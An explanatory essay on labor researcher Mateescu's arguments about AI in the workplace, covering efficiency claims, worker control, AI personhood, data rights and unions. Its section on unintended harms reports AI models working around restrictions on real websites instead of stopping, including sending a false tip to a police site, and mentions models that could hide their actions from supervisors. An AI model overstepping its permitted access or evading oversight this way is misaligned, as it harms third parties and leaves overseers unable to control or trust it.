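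Software that sounds like an expert can also lead employers to pay less for expertise, which the primer calls occupational erosion. The Washington Post said it would hire more "nonprofessional writers" and have an AI editor coach them, and a few months later it laid off many professional staff. That doesn't prove the AI plan led to the layoffs. Mateescu and colleagues rely on the argument that language models only parrot professional language, which has become harder to defend as the models have improved. But their concern about pay doesn't depend on that argument, because employers have even more reason to pay professionals less if AI can do much of their work.

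The fourth trajectory is racial and structural inequality. Workers in jobs that society undervalues, many of them women and people of color, have little say over the tools they must use and so tend to get worse ones. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) traces this through research on social work, home health care and schoolteaching in the United States. For example, schools adopt tutoring software without giving teachers a say, so developers have little reason to learn how teachers work. When the software falls short, developers and school districts often blame the teachers, which makes teachers' expertise seem even less worth consulting.

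Kawakami and colleagues did not compare these occupations with high-status ones, so their review can't show that low status makes the tools fail. They mention that judges and radiologists frequently ignore AI tools too. Status may matter more after a tool fails, because a radiologist is probably freer to ignore a bad tool than a home health aide is. Mateescu and colleagues cite Gallup polling which found that workers with a lot of influence over technology at work tend to be more satisfied with their jobs. That influence may make them more satisfied, although workers who have it probably have better jobs in other ways too.

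The primer draws on published research, press reports and 15 expert interviews. Experts on warehouses and experts on journalism raised similar problems, which makes a common cause plausible. But the researchers had asked for their "top concerns and challenges," which will turn up more harms than benefits. The interviews therefore support using the four trajectories as a list of things to look for when an employer adopts AI, but they can't establish how common each one is or whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

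### Does AI make workers more efficient?

Mateescu and colleagues write that efficiency gains from AI "remain to be proven." Their main example is programming, where they say AI tools have brought only marginal or mixed results and help experienced programmers less. AI has become much better at programming since the primer came out in early 2026, so this part of the argument is probably out of date.

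Nguyen and Mateescu cite a GitHub study in which programmers said the company's Copilot tool took over boring, repetitive tasks and left them more time for meaningful work. But GitHub sells Copilot, and greater enjoyment of the work doesn't necessarily make programmers more productive.

The primer's point about who chooses the measure holds however good the tools are. Executives at Meta told employees to use AI to work "five times faster," which Mateescu and colleagues cite as an example of an arbitrary target. A programmer might meet such a target by writing more code, even if nobody needed it.

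Even a real gain in output may not raise pay. The Danish chatbot users reported saving time, but their earnings did not detectably rise. If an employer raises targets to match what the tool can do, workers may end up with a harder job for the same pay.

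## How does her view bear on AI safety and governance?

In the summary of their 2019 report, Mateescu and Elish write that AI technologies "hold great promise." They expect harm to come from everyday uses of AI that benefit some people and leave many others behind, and they say the perils of AI "have nothing to do with 'killer robots'" or "robot overlords."

Their fieldwork in supermarkets and among farmers could show everyday harms but could not rule out catastrophic ones. Mateescu does not appear to have written since then about catastrophic risk, or about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. She has not debated safety researchers, so one can only compare arguments that each side made for its own purposes.

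Mateescu's reports claim that companies exaggerate what AI can do, and that the harm it causes depends on who controls it. Either claim could make catastrophic risk seem like the wrong thing to worry about. Recent progress in AI has badly weakened the first claim, but the second could be true even if companies aren't exaggerating.

### Do companies exaggerate what AI can do?

In 2024 Nguyen and Mateescu wrote that generative AI "merely responds to prompts by summarizing content." They thought it was still useful to consumers only for things like drafting emails, helping with tutoring and answering general queries. They cited researchers who consider false answers an inherent feature of language models, and others who found that models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated data. They therefore doubted the industry's promise that each new version would bring the technology closer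 to human-level intelligence.

Mateescu and colleagues were still skeptical in March 2026. They wrote that most corporations had struggled to find viable uses for the latest tools, and cited surveys in which most non-managers said AI saved them little or no time.

Some AI systems can do more than summarize existing material. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous mathematical problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant. The proofs establish that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent in general. Both proofs come with versions that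 a computer can check.

But a computer can't check most of what a nurse or a teacher does, so success in mathematics may not carry over to their work. AI's performance is uneven even inside the companies that build it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A manager who saw only the 79% figure might cut staff who were still writing most of that code.

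The overall figure doubled in seven months, from 23% in March. Arguments based on what AI can't do today may soon no longer hold.

Sellers can still exaggerate, no matter how good the best systems become. Nguyen and Mateescu cite a study by the investment firm MMC, which found that 40% of surveyed European start-ups classed as AI companies made no significant use of machine learning. They also describe a New York City chatbot whose false advice could have led businesses to break the law. An employer choosing a product needs to know how well it works, and can't learn that from a proof by an unrelated model.

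### Why control matters even if AI is capable

Legislators in Wisconsin have proposed replacing human translators with AI in the courts and other state institutions, according to Mateescu and colleagues. Bad translations may harm people in court, and someone will have to correct them. Even if the software translates well, the translators lose work and the state keeps the savings. The translators therefore have a reason to want a say in the decision either way.

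More capable AI could strengthen Mateescu's case for worker control while making that control harder for workers to win. Workers can bargain when an employer depends on them. For example, a store that needs attendants to keep its self-checkout running has a problem if they go on strike. As AI systems need less human help, employers can more easily ignore the people who provide it.

### Harms that nobody intended

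Her argument about control assumes that whoever runs a system can get it to do what they want, but safety researchers doubt this. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

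That October, Fortune reported that one of the models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but a more capable model with access to more important systems could do much more damage in the same way.

Nobody at Anthropic wanted to send the police a false tip, and no employer profited from it. A worker-owned company would have faced the same risk if it ran the same model with the same access. Mateescu's proposals don't cover the technical work needed to reduce that risk, such as testing models and restricting what they can access.

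Still, people had decided to give the models live access to the internet, and Anthropic later suspended that access for all its internal evaluations. Someone also has to notice when a model misbehaves, and Mateescu's research on that kind of work is useful to safety researchers. Companies often rely on a person to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Lisa, the self-checkout attendant, had a version of that job. If a company gives someone too many AI agents to watch, or punishes that person for slowing things down, they may provide little real oversight.

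The way companies talk about AI can also weaken oversight. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, describes Boston University research which found that presenting AI agents as digital employees may make people worse at spotting errors and more willing to pass off accountability. People may delegate work to such an agent but supervise it less closely than they would a junior colleague.

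Safety researchers who count on human oversight have good reason to ask who will do it, and whether that person will have the time and authority to do it well. Better working conditions for human supervisors would not be enough, though, if a model acted too quickly for them to follow or hid what it was doing.

### Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

*Getting Beyond the AI Existential Crisis*, from Mateescu's program at Data & Society, objects to an "excessive focus on long-term existential questions" about generative AI and labor. It argues that companies meanwhile take writers' work without paying for it. In one case, someone used AI to make an Asian fashion model look white in a photograph, which deprived her of exposure she needed for her career.

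The essay is mostly about predictions that AI will inevitably transform work, not about human extinction. Its examples show that some harms get too little attention, but not that discussion of the distant future is the cause.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about extinction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

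This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends a year on catastrophic risk may postpone a bill on workplace monitoring even if its members care about both. A survey of the public can't settle whether this happens, but researchers could study committee agendas and grants. Until they do, critics should not treat the distraction as an established fact.

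### AI personhood

Mateescu and some of the people most worried about catastrophic AI agree that the law should not treat AI systems as persons. According to Data & Society, she told HuffPost in October 2025 that AI personhood was "a marketing exercise and a legal maneuver," for an article about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character promoted as an actress. Mateescu said Tilly was no more an actress than Sid the sloth from the *Ice Age* films was an actor.

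In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) argues against AI personhood. The institute works to prevent extreme risks from advanced technology, and it takes "killer robots" seriously enough to support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Brakel's main concern is human control. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and sue. An AI system with those rights could run a company with no human behind it, and use the company's money to lobby politicians. Developers can also copy an AI system millions of times, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless. It is unclear how a court could punish an AI system, since nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter it.

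Brakel's and Mateescu's views are closest on corporate responsibility. Brakel warns that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company would avoid, then let the entity fail when things went wrong. Mateescu's phrase "legal maneuver" fits that worry well. She has a different complaint about marketing, which is that companies present a product as a worker. Mateescu and colleagues make a similar complaint about chatbots presented as therapists or financial advisers, which profit from "the semblance of expertise."

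As AI systems become more capable, Mateescu's dismissal of AI personhood as marketing becomes harder to defend, while Brakel's fears about control become more serious.

Neither of them fully answers the moral case for personhood. Brakel describes the Sentience Institute's view that legal rights would help protect AI systems if they turn out to be able to suffer. A company may have selfish reasons for wanting its product to have rights, but the product might still be able to suffer. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* accordingly opposes laws that rule out personhood. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Someone can agree with Mateescu about Tilly Norwood and still think these states acted too soon.

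### What Mateescu proposes

Mateescu told the Siegel Family Endowment that public debate about workers mostly concerns guardrails, retraining and their part in designing technology. She finds this too narrow because it usually takes the employer's decision to adopt AI for granted. A guardrail might stop scheduling software from assigning illegal shifts, for example, but the staff would still have no say over whether to use the software or who gains from it.

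Mateescu also doesn't think employee status is enough to protect workers. In a March 2024 op-ed for Tech Policy Press, *New Technologies Require Thinking More Expansively About Protecting Workers*, she calls existing labor protections "wholly inadequate" against surveillance and AI, even for regular employees. Making gig workers employees would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Her 2023 report covers data rights in the most detail. California lets employees of large businesses see, correct or delete the data their employer holds about them, and stop the employer from selling it. Many legislatures look to the European Union for such rights, according to Veena Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025), and the EU has added specific protections for platform workers.

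Mateescu supports data rights but thinks they give workers little power by themselves. A worker may learn that an algorithm has lowered her pay and still be unable to raise it. She would also need time to read the policies, and she can't easily refuse to share data when her job depends on it.

This matters more as companies look for new kinds of training data. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) calls on Congress to act as the robotics industry collects data from people at work. A photograph in the article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, wearing cameras on their heads to record their movements. Investment in robotics start-ups grew by 185% in 2026, to about $10 billion a quarter, so demand for such recordings will probably grow too.

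Some laws limit what employers may do with data, so workers don't have to police its use themselves. New York and California restrict warehouse quotas and ban employers from firing workers for missing a quota that interferes with rest or bathroom breaks. Mateescu also discusses proposals to ban some data collection outright. Dubal, for instance, wants to stop gig companies from gathering data to work out the lowest pay each worker will accept, a practice that more accurate data would only make more effective.

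Nguyen and Mateescu suggest banning contracts that give companies permanent rights to a person's face or voice, and perhaps creating a right to "retire" a synthetic image or voice. Consent rules like New York's protect a model only when she signs, and she may badly need the job then. A right to retire the replica would let her change her mind later.

Workers can also collect their own data. When the delivery company Shipt adopted a more opaque pay formula, researchers and a labor group built a tool that gathered workers' pay records to find out how the formula worked. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Mateescu co-wrote, discusses such collectives as a way to hold platforms to account. But in 2021 DoorDash changed its code to block Para, an app that showed drivers tips they could not otherwise see,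 which effectively killed the app. Mateescu concludes that data is "secondary to questions of institutional power."

That is why she considers unions so important. The Teamsters' contract with UPS bars the company from disciplining workers based on data alone, and some unions bargain over whether an employer may introduce a technology at all.

### A test at Politico

A union contract can give workers a way to challenge their employer's use of AI. The contract at the news organization Politico included terms on AI, and in 2025 an arbitrator ruled that management had broken them. Mateescu and colleagues report that Politico's AI editorial tools did not meet journalistic standards of quality.

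The journalists had terms they could enforce, unlike workers whose employer has only published a set of AI principles. But management had already introduced the tools by the time an arbitrator ruled that it shouldn't have. The ruling also depended partly on the tools' poor quality. If a later version met the standard, a clause about quality would not stop Politico from using it to replace reporters. To prevent that, the union would need terms on jobs, pay or the decision to adopt AI, which would apply however good the tools became.

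Few workers could bring such a case. Mateescu and colleagues cite a Brookings report that found a "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have unions or similar organizations. Bargaining may therefore help the most exposed workers least, unless governments make unions easier to form or extend agreements to whole industries.

### Retraining and the cost of worker control

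Governments and employers more often offer retraining. Mateescu and colleagues object that nobody has clearly defined "AI literate," so workers may spend time on courses without knowing whether employers will value them. They cite research in Atlanta by their colleague Anuli Akanegbu, who found that the difference between a "prompt engineer" and a "vibe coder" has more to do with social status than skill. Teaching workers to use a tool also doesn't ensure that employers will pay them fairly for that skill.

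This is a good argument against relying on retraining alone. Retraining is still worth offering, since a worker who has lost her job may need new skills long before anyone reforms the labor market.

Employers and governments often say that worker control would hold back innovation. According to Mateescu and colleagues, the US government's AI Action Plan signals that limits on technology companies, including those meant to protect workers, would obstruct innovation. They see this argument mainly as cover for corporate power. A stronger version of the objection is that workers who can delay a technology may harm people who have no say in the bargaining. If the nurses at Duke had blocked the sepsis system because it gave them extra work, patients' health would have suffered.

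Workers can have a say over AI adoption without having a veto. In their 2023 contract talks, Hollywood's screenwriters asked for control over how they used generative AI, and for full credit and pay, but did not push as a group for a ban. The Duke nurses might likewise have accepted the sepsis system in return for more staff. Mateescu and colleagues also cite Gallup polling in which workers with "high agency" at work were more likely to adopt generative AI. This counts against the assumption that workers will usually use such control to keep AI out. It doesn't show that worker control speeds up adoption, because people with more freedom may have jobs in which AI is more useful.
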